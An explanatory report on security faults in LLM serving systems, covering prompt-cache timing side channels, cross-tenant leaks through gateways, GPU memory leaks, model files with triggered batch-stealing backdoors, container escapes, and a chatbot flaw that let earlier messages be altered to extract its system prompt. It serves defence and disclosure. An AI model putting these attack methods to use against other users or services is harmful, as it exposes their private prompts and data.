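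Replaying the trace crashed a fresh copy of SGLang 0.5.10.post1 in about ten seconds. The crash came some time after the requests that caused it, so the server's log showed mostly normal work just beforehand. An operator with only the log would have had trouble telling which customers had sent those requests. The attacker needs access to a server that offers several adapters and must send enough requests to fill much of its cache. Zhao and colleagues give no CVE number or fixed version for this fault either.

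A client can also slow others down through the KV cache without exploiting a bug. The cache has limited space, so the engine has to discard old entries to store new ones. *Preserving Admission Responsibility in Multi-Tenant Large Language Model Prefix Caches* (2026) studies a system where tenants can't read one another's entries but compete for the same memory. In this system, an attacker with an ordinary account can keep sending new prompts that push out other tenants' entries, which the engine then has to compute again.

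### Learning what someone else asked

An engine returns the first token sooner when it reuses the KV cache for a *prefix*, the opening text that two prompts have in common. If all customers share one cache, a fast first token can reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same prefix.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 companies' services for this in September and October 2024. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, so almost certainly no one else had sent the same text. They sent a prompt from one account, the victim's, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending from another account and measured the time to the first token. For comparison, they also timed completely new prompts.

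They collected 250 times of each kind. Network delays and busy servers affect individual times, so the researchers compared the two groups as a whole. For every time *t*, let *F*<sub>hit</sub>(*t*) be the share of replies to the repeated prompts that arrived within *t*, and *F*<sub>miss</sub>(*t*) the same for the new prompts. The test used the largest gap between them:

*D* = max<sub>*t*</sub> [*F*<sub>hit</sub>(*t*) − *F*<sub>miss</sub>(*t*)]

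If the cache made no difference, *D* would usually be small. The researchers counted a service as caching prompts only if chance would produce a gap as large as the one they measured less than once in 100 million tests. They used an even stricter standard when they ran several tests on one service. They tested first with a single account, then with two accounts in the same organization, and finally with two unrelated accounts.

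Eight of the 17 companies cached prompts in a way the test could detect, and seven of those shared at least one model's cache among unrelated customers:

| Company | Model with a shared cache | Times the victim had to send the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks, Perplexity, Replicate | Llama chat models | 1 |
| Deep Infra, Lepton | Llama chat models | 5 |
| OpenAI, Microsoft Azure | text-embedding-3-small | 25 |

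The model offered by OpenAI and Azure turns text into vectors for uses such as search. Both services probably spread requests over many servers with separate caches, so the victim had to repeat the prompt before the attacker was likely to reach a server that had cached it. This makes an attack on a single private message less practical. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organization, as both companies documented.

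A service that passes this test may still cache prompts. DeepSeek reported cached tokens in its replies, but its response times showed no detectable difference. The timing signal also weakened as prompts or their shared prefixes got shorter. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) finds that the signal's strength also depends on model size, hardware and system load, although Gu and colleagues saw no clear effect of model size on one company's service.

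Timing can also reveal the provider's own secrets. Stored results can be reused for a text with a different ending only if each token's results depend just on the tokens before it, an arrangement called a *decoder-only* architecture. Gu and colleagues could therefore infer from response times that OpenAI's embedding model was decoder-only, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Anyone with a single account could have done this, even if the cache was private.

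The researchers reported their findings to the companies in October 2024. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the embedding model before the paper came out.

### From recognizing a prompt to reading it

The audit showed that an attacker could check a guess about someone's prompt. In principle, an attacker could recover the whole prompt by guessing and checking one token at a time. Gu and colleagues tried this and failed. One more cached token saved too little time to measure reliably, and one wrong guess spoiled all the later ones. The attacker also couldn't simply repeat a measurement, because sending a guess caches it, so the next reply would be fast even if the guess was wrong.

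How hard it is to guess another user's prompt also depends on the engine. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that vLLM matches prompts in blocks of several tokens, while SGLang can match any number. If a block has 16 tokens, an attacker learns nothing until all 16 are right. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a completely unknown block could take up to 100,000<sup>16</sup>, or 10<sup>80</sup>, guesses. An attacker who already knows 15 of the 16 tokens needs at most 100,000, and far fewer if the missing token is something like a common first name. Forms and standard letters with a few private details are therefore much easier targets than free conversation.

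Other researchers have recovered prompts under favourable conditions. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory attack that needed more than 200 measurements for each token and cleared the cache between them. Some engines first serve the requests that match the most cached text. According to *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), an attack called PromptPeek uses the resulting changes in serving order, instead of small delays, to tell which guess at a prompt matched, and needs only an ordinary user's access.

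PromptPeek was tested on an engine that the researchers controlled. *KeyPooling* (2026) reports recovering prompts through a commercial relay, a service that forwards customers' requests to a model provider, without access to the model's weights. The study recorded the victim's and the attacker's requests separately to avoid mistaking the attacker's own guesses for the victim's text. Gu and colleagues had good reason in early 2025 to doubt that these attacks threatened real services, but that doubt is now harder to justify where customers share a cache.

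Even with a private cache, an attacker who can watch a user's network traffic may be able to learn about their conversation without needing an account with the service. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes an attack on chat services that sent each token in its own encrypted packet. The size of each packet revealed the length of its token, and a model trained on patterns of token lengths reconstructed 29% of the responses and inferred the topic of 55%.

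### When a gateway makes strangers look like one customer

Many providers now keep a separate cache for each organization. For example, Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* states that other customers' projects can't use a project's cached prompts for Claude models. This separation works only if the provider can tell which customer sent each request, and a gateway can hide the customer's identity.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, in November and December 2025. By default, OpenRouter forwards its users' requests with its own API keys, so the provider sees them all as coming from one organization. Fahey sent prompts from two unrelated accounts, first directly to OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks and then through OpenRouter. The method closely resembled that of Gu and colleagues but also used the cached-token counts that some providers report with each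 answer.

| Provider | Shared between accounts directly? | Shared through OpenRouter? |
|---|---|---|
| Groq | No | Yes, in every test that reported cached tokens |
| Fireworks | No | Yes, according to response times |
| OpenAI | No | In 4.8% of tests |

Fireworks shared its cache among all users in 2024, so the direct test is good evidence that it has since fixed the problem. Through OpenRouter, its average reply took 386 milliseconds with a cached prefix and 428 without. The 42-millisecond difference is too small to mean much in one reply, but it was clear over 250 pairs.

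Caches were separate again when OpenRouter's users supplied their own provider keys. Fahey used random prompts and already knew what the victim had sent, so the study showed that strangers shared a cache but did not show that an attacker could read their prompts. The attacker needs an OpenRouter account and must use the same provider and model as the victim.

It is unclear who is responsible, as it is when a filter and a model come from different suppliers. The providers separated organizations and OpenRouter forwarded requests, as each had promised, but neither separated OpenRouter's users from one another. Fahey recommends that the gateway send an identifier for each user and that providers keep a separate cache for each one. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the test code, but did not respond after Fahey gave it access.

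An ordinary prefix cache can expose a prompt, but it shouldn't change an answer, because it reuses results that the engine would otherwise recompute. Some newer caches also reuse a passage's stored results when different text comes before it, and those results can carry traces of the text that originally preceded the passage. *HijackKV* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this reuse to control a model's output. Earlier attacks of this type required direct access to the server's cache.

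### Data left in a GPU's memory

In January 2024, Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969), a flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. These chips store intermediate results in small areas of fast memory called *local memory*. The affected GPUs did not clear this memory between programs, so one program could read what the previous one had left there.

The researchers ran llama.cpp on an AMD graphics card while another user's program read the data llama.cpp left behind on the card. One question to a seven-billion-parameter model leaked about 181 megabytes, enough to reconstruct the answer quite accurately. The attacker needed no administrator rights but had to run a program on the same GPU, so a customer who could only send prompts to a shared model could not have done this.

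Apple had fixed some of its newer chips by the time the flaw was disclosed, and Qualcomm and Imagination had released fixes for some products. AMD planned an optional setting for its drivers. The researchers did not find the flaw in NVIDIA's GPUs, which most large inference services use. The flaw was mainly a danger on phones, laptops and other machines where several programs share one GPU.

LeftoverLocals involved the chip's own memory and programs that the operating system should have kept apart. The mistake alleged in the disputed vLLM report is similar but occurs inside one program, where anyone who can send requests would be able to exploit it. Clearing a GPU's memory between programs would not prevent that, because the engine handles different customers' requests without restarting.

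### Models that mix up a batch

A model can leak data between requests in a batch even if the engine handles them correctly. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who changes the model's architecture, the list of operations it performs, before the operator installs it. The added operations do nothing until a prompt begins with a secret phrase, then copy data from one place in the batch to another.

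One version of the attack sends the attacker the answer meant for another user, and another sends the victim an answer that the attacker controls. Both always work once the secret phrase activates them, but neither directly reveals the victim's prompt. To obtain the prompt, the attacker can alter the model's internal values so that the model tends to repeat the prompt before answering, which works often but not always.

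An attacker therefore has to supply or tamper with the model and also get a request into the same batch as the victim's. That is much harder than opening an account, but the publisher of a popular model or an employee who prepares models for release could do it. Küchler and colleagues built the attack in ONNX, a format whose fixed list of operations prevents a model file from running arbitrary code. That restriction doesn't stop this attack, because ordinary ONNX operations can copy numbers from one part of a batch to another.

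Some models leak between requests by accident. Küchler and colleagues found more than 200 on Hugging Face that did so because of *dynamic quantization*, which chooses how coarsely to round numbers while the model is running. A common method stores each number as a whole number from −127 to 127, with a step size of

*s* = max |*x*| / 127

One user's request can reduce the precision of another's when requests in a batch share a rounding step based on the batch's largest value. If that value is 1.27, the step is 0.01, and 0.3 remains 0.3. If another user's request contains a value of 127, the step becomes 1, and 0.3 is rounded to 0. To prevent this, the model can calculate a separate step for each request.

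Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialized parts of the network, can have a similar problem. In some designs, each part selects a limited number of tokens from the whole batch, so another user's tokens can displace yours. Küchler and colleagues cite earlier work that used this to extract other users' data, though inefficiently. Accidental leaks of these kinds are more likely to change an answer slightly than to reveal a whole prompt.

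### Sharing a host with someone else's model

Some companies let customers upload their own models and run them on shared machines. An uploaded model may include code, so these companies have to assume some customers will run hostile programs. They usually put each model in a *container*, which gives a program its own files and network settings but shares the operating system's core with other containers.

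In April 2024, Wiz reported that its researchers had run code on Hugging Face's inference service by uploading a malicious pickle-based model. They then obtained credentials from the cloud machine's metadata service and gained wider access to the cluster. Wiz warned that an attacker could have reached other customers' models. Hugging Face fixed the problems.

A month later, Wiz described a similar weakness at Replicate. Its researchers uploaded a model in a container that ran their own code. The container shared a network with another program, which had an open connection to the Redis server that queued customers' requests. That connection was already authenticated, so the researchers could insert commands into it without the password and interfere with other customers' requests and results. Replicate fixed the flaw after Wiz reported it privately in January 2024.

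A flaw in the software that creates a container can break the container's isolation, even if its network settings are careful. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which many AI hosts rely on, gives containers access to GPUs. In July 2025, Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the toolkit that let a malicious container take full control of the machine it ran on, including any other customers' models there. The flaw affected versions up to 1.17.7, and version 1.17.8 fixed it.

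In all three cases, the attacker had to upload a model or container that ran code. Customers who can only send prompts to a model chosen by the host would first need another flaw, such as one that lets a request run code in the engine. A host that accepts uploaded models lets every customer run code from the start, so putting each customer's models in a separate virtual machine, with its own operating system, is safer than relying on containers alone.

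## Which faults give wrong results without a crash?

A *logic bug* is code that runs as the programmer wrote it but doesn't do what the programmer intended. The program neither stops nor reports an error, because no instruction has failed. For example, a photo service might turn every picture upside down before passing it to the model, then return a wrong label with high confidence. Liu and colleagues found that many engine bugs don't cause a crash. Most of those bugs are probably no use to an attacker.

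A logic bug becomes a vulnerability when someone can trigger it on purpose or profit from it. Suppose a marketplace scans sellers' pictures for forbidden goods, and a bug makes it skip the scan for a random 1% of uploads. Honest sellers would never notice, but a dishonest seller could exploit the bug even without choosing which uploads it affects. Uploading the same picture 100 times gives a 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63% chance that at least one copy skips the scan.

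### Arithmetic that goes wrong quietly

Stevens and colleagues considered an attacker who wants a machine-learning program to give wrong results but may not want control of the machine. They divided such programs into components and listed the faults that could corrupt each one.

| Component | What it does | Likely faults | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extraction | Turns a file into numbers | Missing checks on the input | Wrong answers, a crash or code execution |
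| Prediction | Computes the answer | Overflow, underflow, NaN, lost precision | Wrong answers |
| Cost function and minimization | Measure the model's errors and adjust its weights during training | Overflow, underflow, NaN, lost precision | A badly trained model, or training that never ends |
| Model representation | Stores the trained model | Lost precision | Wrong answers |
| Clustering | Groups similar inputs | Overflow, underflow, NaN, lost precision | Wrong groups |

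Most of these faults come from *floating-point* numbers, which computers use for fractions and very large values. These numbers have a maximum size and a limited number of significant digits. A result above the maximum becomes infinity (overflow), and one too close to zero becomes zero (underflow). A calculation with no meaningful answer, such as infinity divided by infinity, gives NaN ("not a number").

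Classifiers often turn raw scores into probabilities with this formula:

*p*<sub>i</sub> = *e*<sup>*x*<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> *e*<sup>*x*<sub>j</sub></sup>

If the scores for "cat" and "dog" are 1,000 and 999, the correct softmax probabilities are 73% and 27%. But *e*<sup>1000</sup> is far above the largest 64-bit floating-point number, about 1.8 × 10<sup>308</sup>. A program that applies the softmax formula directly divides infinity by infinity and gets NaN for both animals. Programs usually avoid this by first subtracting the largest score from every score. The scores become 0 and −1, which give the same probabilities without the overflow.

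Arithmetic on a NaN nearly always produces another NaN, so one bad value can spread through the rest of the calculation. Comparisons are more dangerous, because "NaN is greater than 0.9" and "NaN is less than 0.9" are both false. A filter that blocks pictures scoring above 0.9 would therefore let through a picture whose score is NaN, while a filter that allows only pictures scoring below 0.9 would block it. Stevens and colleagues point out that machine-learning code is especially prone to NaNs because it often computes logarithms and square roots. A cost function that always returns NaN can keep training running forever without improving the model.

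Lost precision is harder to spot because the result still looks like an ordinary number. A 64-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to 2<sup>53</sup>, or 9,007,199,254,740,992. Adding 1 to that value gives a result that rounds back to it. Python's integers have no such limit, so converting a very large one to floating point can change its value.

Stevens and colleagues found a fault of this kind in Scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, and in NumPy, which it relies on. If a programmer did not specify the type of number in an array, NumPy inferred it, and it assigned some mixtures a general type called "object", in which each number keeps its own format. Scikit-learn checked that the training and prediction data had the same type, but the check passed if both were "object", even when the numbers inside had different formats. With very large numbers, this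 drastically changed the coefficients of a linear regression, a simple model that fits a line to data, and its predictions were wrong.

### Turning a wrong answer into a crash

A fuzzer can automatically detect crashes but not wrong answers. Stevens and colleagues addressed this with *steered fuzzing*, which makes the program crash whenever it gives a wrong answer.

Researchers used a fuzzer called American Fuzzy Lop to test a face detector that came with OpenCV. The fuzzer made small changes to the file of a head-and-shoulders photograph in which the detector had found a face. The researchers altered the face-detection program in two places. If OpenCV crashed while reading an image, the program exited normally, so the fuzzer ignored the crash. If the detector finished and reported no faces, an added line of code deliberately crashed the program. The fuzzer therefore reported only images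 that OpenCV could read but in which the detector found no face.

After 10.1 million variations, the fuzzer produced a valid JPEG file that still clearly showed a face when opened in Google Photos. OpenCV's image code rendered it incorrectly, so the detector received a damaged version and found no face. The researchers repeated the process five times and got such a picture every time.

An attacker who alters a stop sign to fool a classifier has to tailor the change to that classifier, often over many attempts. The face picture depends on OpenCV's image code rather than the trained model, so it works the first time and should work against any detector that uses the same code. It is also a preprocessing mismatch, since a guard looking at the file would see a person the software missed.

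Steered fuzzing needs an input with a known correct answer, and a person still has to check the crashes it finds. The added line crashes the program whenever the detector finds no face, including when the fuzzer's changes have ruined the face. The program would also crash on an image that the decoder draws correctly but the model misreads, which is a weakness of the model. In this case, comparing OpenCV's picture with Google's showed that the cause was a software fault.

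The researchers found seven bugs in all, some with the fuzzer and some by reading the code:

| Program | Fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | Memory corruption when releasing an image (CVE-2016-1516) | Possible code execution |
| OpenCV | Memory corruption from damaged parts of a file (CVE-2016-1517) | Crash |
| OpenCV | Incorrect drawing of some valid JPEG files | Missed faces |
| libarchive | Memory corruption when unpacking an archive (CVE-2016-1541) | Code execution |
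| Malheur | Missing bounds check | Wrong clusters |
| Malheur | Conversion from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers | Lost precision, but no wrong clusters in tests |
| Scikit-learn and NumPy | Conversion of very large numbers | Wrong predictions |

Malheur groups reports on malicious programs by behaviour to help analysts tell which programs belong to the same family. It used libarchive to unpack the reports, and a corrupted archive could make it write outside a buffer and overwrite its table of numbers for other files. An attacker could thus change how Malheur grouped files they had not supplied, which they could not do just by disguising their own. The demonstration worked with address randomization turned off, so a real attacker would probably have needed another flaw to find the table.

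Malheur's developer fixed the bounds check in March 2016, and libarchive 3.2.0 fixed the unpacking flaw that May. OpenCV's maintainers acknowledged their three bugs and planned to fix them in later releases.

The researchers suggested guarding against images that crash OpenCV by first opening each picture with a different library and rejecting it if that fails. This check rejected all but 7 of the 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV. But it accepted the pictures with missed faces, because they were valid files and the fault was in how the program handled them.

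### Why fuzzers struggle with neural networks

American Fuzzy Lop is a *coverage-guided* fuzzer, meaning it keeps the inputs that reach new code and varies them further. This works well on an image decoder, which has separate code for each colour format, compression method and type of damage. Each new branch the fuzzer reaches gives it a starting point for finding others.

A coverage-guided fuzzer looks for inputs that make a program take new branches, but a simple neural network has few branches. Whatever the input, the network multiplies it by its weights, adds the results and repeats this for each layer. Xiao and colleagues point out that the fuzzer can therefore miss even a simple error in the model's calculations, such as a division by zero.

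Suppose a program divides every pixel in a picture by the standard deviation of the pixels' brightness, a measure of how much it varies. This works for ordinary photographs but fails for a uniform picture, whose standard deviation is zero. If the fuzzer happens to reduce the standard deviation from 50 to 2, it has come much closer to the fault. But it discards that picture because the program has run the same lines of code as before.

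Steered fuzzing found the missed face despite this, probably because the fault was in the JPEG code, which has many branches to explore. Adding a deliberate crash would help less with a fault deep in a network's arithmetic, because coverage still wouldn't show whether the fuzzer was getting closer to it. One remedy is to guide the fuzzer by another measure, such as the smallest divisor or the largest value in each run. GRIEF took a similar approach when it found requests that seemed to corrupt other users' answers.

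### Three faults at Anthropic

Between August and early September 2025, three overlapping bugs made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. No attacker was involved, and the trained models had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes each bug in unusual detail.

On August 5, Anthropic's system began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which were set up for a forthcoming version that could handle a million tokens of context. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

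About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Even a rare fault can reach many heavy users. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, the chance of at least one misrouted request among 45 would be

1 − 0.992<sup>45</sup> ≈ 30%

Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that a follow-up message usually went to the same server as the one before, so some users got a series of poor answers while others had no trouble. Misrouting affected customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds much less, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic began deploying a fix on September 4 and scheduled the last part for September 18.

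On August 25, a separate configuration mistake affected servers that used TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A Thai word might appear in the middle of an answer to an English question, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2 and now tests for unexpected characters before it deploys new software.

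The remaining bug was in *sampling*, the step that picks the next token. The model gives every possible token a probability, and the program keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99. It then picks one of those at random. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was 0, and added a workaround.

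The cause was a difference in precision. Anthropic's models compute probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) could convert some operations to 32 bits for speed. Suppose a 32-bit operation calculates the highest probability as 0.4005 and uses it as a cut-off, while a 16-bit operation rounds the same probability to about 0.4004. The most likely token then falls just below the cut-off, and the program discards it.

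On August 26, 2025, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed an earlier bug and removed the workaround for it. The workaround had also been hiding a worse bug in *approximate top-k*, a shortcut that quickly finds the most likely tokens. The shortcut was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, where they hardly matter. Because of a compiler fault, it sometimes returned completely wrong tokens, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Its behaviour also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

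Anthropic confirmed that this bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5. It believes the bug may also have affected Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests, although it could not reproduce the problem on Sonnet 4. It undid the change for all three models and switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens, which is slightly less efficient.

An outsider would have had trouble exploiting the sampling bug, because batch sizes depend partly on other people's traffic. The routing bug would have been a better target if the two groups of servers had differed in their safety checks, but the postmortem describes no such difference.

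### Checks that covered only part of the input

In some logic bugs, a security check works, but the program applies it to the wrong data or to only some of the data it should cover.

*Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes an analysis of the train operator's website chatbot by Ross Donald of the security company Pen Test Partners. Each time a customer wrote a message, the browser sent the entire conversation to Eurostar's server. A filter checked messages, and those that passed could carry a cryptographic signature as proof. But the server verified only the latest message's signature. Donald found that a user could alter earlier messages, which "would be fed straight into the model as trusted context".

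Donald used this to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt and the name of the underlying model. The chatbot's answers could also include web-page code that the customer's browser would run, and the server accepted made-up conversation and message IDs. Donald thought these faults together might let an attacker plant code in another customer's chat, but did not test this.

Eurostar told City AM, in *Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that no sensitive customer data was at risk. mldangelo, a developer of Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing language-model applications, argues that most of the findings were not vulnerabilities, because Donald had shown no access to other people's data and no unauthorized action, and some AI companies publish their system prompts anyway. mldangelo considers the unsafe display of web-page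 code the clearest security bug, though it had only been shown to affect the attacker's own browser.

That seems a fair assessment of the harm at the time, and it is consistent with the CVE Program's rule that bypassing a detection filter does not normally count as a vulnerability. But the signature check was plainly a software fault, since a better model would not make the server verify the older messages. If Eurostar had later let the chatbot change bookings, the same bug could have become dangerous with no change to the faulty code. Donald's main concern was what would happen once the chatbot could handle personal data or accounts.

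The simplest fix for this fault is to store the conversation on the server, so that the browser sends only the new message. If the browser has to send everything, the server must verify every signature. Each signature should also cover the message's place in the conversation, or someone could rearrange approved messages to change their meaning. Willing reports that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing, although Donald still wondered whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue.

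Microsoft had a similar problem with email in 2026. Its Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat can summarize a worker's emails, and companies can label emails confidential to keep Copilot from using them. According to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Copilot still read and summarized labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The inbox was unaffected, though sent replies could presumably include the original emails, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*.

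In a statement reproduced in Knutsson's *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*, Microsoft says the fault gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". Copilot returned emails to the person who wrote them. Microsoft also says its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact", but that the behaviour "did not meet our intended Copilot experience".

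The claim about access controls is reasonable, because no one could read a colleague's drafts. The claim about data protection policies is harder to accept. A company may want a confidential label to keep an email out of an AI system altogether, even when the email's author is the one asking, and here the label failed to do that. A worker could also have pasted a summary into another document without realizing that it came from protected material. There is no report of anyone using the fault to steal information. Shrivastava (2026) notes in *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* that a warning about the fault appeared on an IT dashboard of NHS England, part of Britain's health service. The NHS said that only the authors could see the processed emails and that no patient data had been exposed.

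Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February and has since deployed a configuration update to business customers worldwide. It has not disclosed how many organisations were affected.

A test of Copilot that used only a labelled email in the inbox would have passed. To catch the fault, testers would have needed to put a labelled email in every folder and confirm that Copilot refused to summarize each one. Similarly, Eurostar's testers could have put forbidden text in each position in a conversation. Programmers tend to test that a feature does what users want, and a missing refusal doesn't stop users from doing anything they want.

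### Why these faults last for weeks

Operators usually learn of a server crash within minutes. But when Copilot summarized a confidential draft, the user got a useful summary and had little reason to complain. Even the fault's start date is uncertain. TechRadar reports that it was first identified on January 21, 2026, while Knutsson says it began that day.

With language models, varied answers are normal, so a few bad ones don't stand out. Anthropic says its tests did not capture the problems that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A standard benchmark is also a poor tool for finding a rare fault. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. Its score will vary by chance with a standard deviation of

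√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

If a bug misroutes 8 of 1,000 questions (0.8%), the model's expected score falls by only about 0.6 points even if it gets all 8 wrong, which is well within the normal variation. Such a bug is easier to find by sending the same input to two servers and comparing the probabilities they calculate, because even a small fault can change them much more than rounding would.

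The routing bug also depended on how Anthropic directed real traffic, so a test on a separate, correctly configured server would have missed it. Anthropic plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, and has developed tests that better distinguish working from broken software.

User reports were confusing because the three bugs had different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints increased sharply on August 29, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to that day's routine change in traffic. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers. Weakening those rules to find bugs faster would put customers' privacy at risk.

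Users tend to blame the model or the company's motives. Willison (2025) notes that Anthropic's interim notice responded to users' accusations, and Anthropic says in its postmortem that it never reduces a model's quality because of demand, time of day or server load. A customer who sees only the answers can't easily tell a deliberate reduction from a software fault. The company can't always quickly identify every model a fault affects, either. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company added Opus 3 to the list of models affected by the sampling bug on September 12, more than two weeks after deploying the faulty code.

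In 2017, Xiao and colleagues similarly noted that when a classifier fails on some group of inputs, it is hard to tell whether it had too little training or someone has manipulated it. An operator who assumes the cause is poor training may retrain the model and leave the faulty software in place.

Maintainers may not regard a logic bug as a security problem, even when researchers identify it. Three of the seven bugs that Stevens and colleagues found received CVE numbers, and all three could crash a program or run code. The bugs that produced wrong predictions or clusters, including the Malheur memory fault that let an attacker alter other people's data, received none. Maintainers marked many of these bugs "WONTFIX", meaning they did not intend to fix them.

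## How exposed are running services, and how soon are flaws attacked?

A CVE record shows that someone found a flaw. Three further claims each need their own evidence: that a stranger can reach a server with that flaw, that someone has attacked such a server, and that an attack did damage. News reports often conflate these claims.

| Claim | What would show it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw exists | Someone made the software fail in a test | An engineer crashed Triton with thousands of tiny chunks |
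| A vulnerable server is reachable | A scan found servers that answered strangers and had the fault | Hundreds of GPU servers exposed the debugging functions of NVIDIA's monitoring tool |
| Someone tried to exploit it | A server recorded the request | An outsider probed a decoy LMDeploy server |
| The attack did harm | Someone lost data, money or computing power | Intruders mined cryptocurrency on other people's machines |

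### Counting servers from outside

An internet scanner tries to connect to a port on a huge number of addresses and records which ones answer. Lumelsky's team at Oligo found thousands of open ZeroMQ ports this way. Many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so an open port alone doesn't show whether the program behind it is an inference engine or whether it unpickles the messages it receives. The count is good evidence that operators leave these ports open, but a poor estimate of how many servers an attacker could take over.

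Ollama is easier to identify because it returns details of its models to any client that requests them. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a joint scan by the security company SentinelOne and the internet-mapping company Censys, which recorded 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. This is a cumulative count, and far fewer hosts were probably online on any one day. 36% of the hosts appeared only once, while 13%, or about 23,000, appeared more than 100 times each and made up 76% of all observations. The smaller count is more relevant to an attacker who needs a server that will still be online a week later.

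The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reports a larger figure from Cyera, which discovered CVE-2026-7482, the flaw that leaks Ollama's memory. Cyera estimates that the flaw likely affects over 300,000 servers. Such counts can differ from one another and from the number of vulnerable machines for several reasons.

- **Changing addresses.** SentinelLABS found 56% of its hosts on telecom networks of the type that includes home internet providers, which often give customers new addresses. If a scanner identifies computers by address, one that gets a new address every week will count as 42 computers in 293 days.
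- **Decoys.** Researchers run *honeypots*, fake or deliberately vulnerable servers that record attacks, and these answer scanners too. SentinelLABS does not mention removing them.
- **Updates.** A server that already has Ollama's fix still answers a scanner, so a count of vulnerable servers has to check each one's version.

Even an updated server lets strangers run its models at the owner's expense if it is open to everyone. SentinelLABS considers *tool calling*, in which a model outputs a request to run a program or read a file, the most severe risk in its data. It found that 48% of the hosts advertised this ability. The risk seems overstated, because a host that advertises tool calling may have no tools connected to it. Ollama reports the ability for any model that can write such requests, but the program that called Ollama has to carry them out.

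The scan of NVIDIA's monitoring tool avoided some of these difficulties. The tool publishes a unique ID for each GPU, so researchers can recognize the same chip at a new address. According to Help Net Security, Lava's researchers counted more than 12,000 different GPUs belonging to nearly 300 organisations in four scans between March and May 2026. They also distinguished the quarter of servers that exposed the debugging functions from those that only revealed information. Voltage Park, the cloud company with the largest group of exposed servers, said its customers had installed all the exposed copies on its servers, so it had to contact them to get the problem fixed.

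### How soon does an attack follow?

The best-documented case is CVE-2026-33626, a flaw that let callers make LMDeploy fetch internal addresses. Sysdig, which sells cloud security software, set up a decoy running a vulnerable version shortly after the advisory appeared, and recorded the first attack 12 hours and 31 minutes after publication (*CVE-2026-33626*, 2026). But the advisory came out in stages, so the delay depends on which stage counts as publication.

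| Starting point | Time until the attack |
|---|---|
| Advisory on LMDeploy's own project page, April 18, 2026 | 84 hours 26 minutes |
| Record created in the National Vulnerability Database, April 20 | 30 hours 19 minutes |
| Advisory on GitHub's main list, April 21 | 12 hours 31 minutes |

Sysdig uses the last of these because only people watching LMDeploy's own page would have seen the earlier advisory. That is reasonable, but the attacker may have been one of them, with three and a half days to prepare. The measured time could also be too long, because a decoy can't record attacks from before it existed, and someone may have attacked a real server sooner.

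The attacker sent ten requests in about eight minutes from a Hong Kong address that may have been a relay. The attacker first tried to make the server fetch its own cloud credentials, then looked for a Redis data store on the same machine, tested whether the server could contact outside machines, and asked for a list of the server's functions. The attacker also called one of those functions, which disconnects machines that share the work of running a model, but didn't name a machine to disconnect. In the last three requests, the attacker looked for a database and other web services on the machine.

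The last requests were 17 to 19 seconds apart. Sysdig calls them a scripted sweep, but a person pasting in addresses could easily have kept up that pace. Sysdig argues that language models help attackers turn advisories into working attacks, but it presents no evidence that this attacker used one. The advisory named the faulty file, the setting and the missing check, so a skilled person would hardly have needed help. Nobody had published attack code on GitHub or in the main collections at the time.

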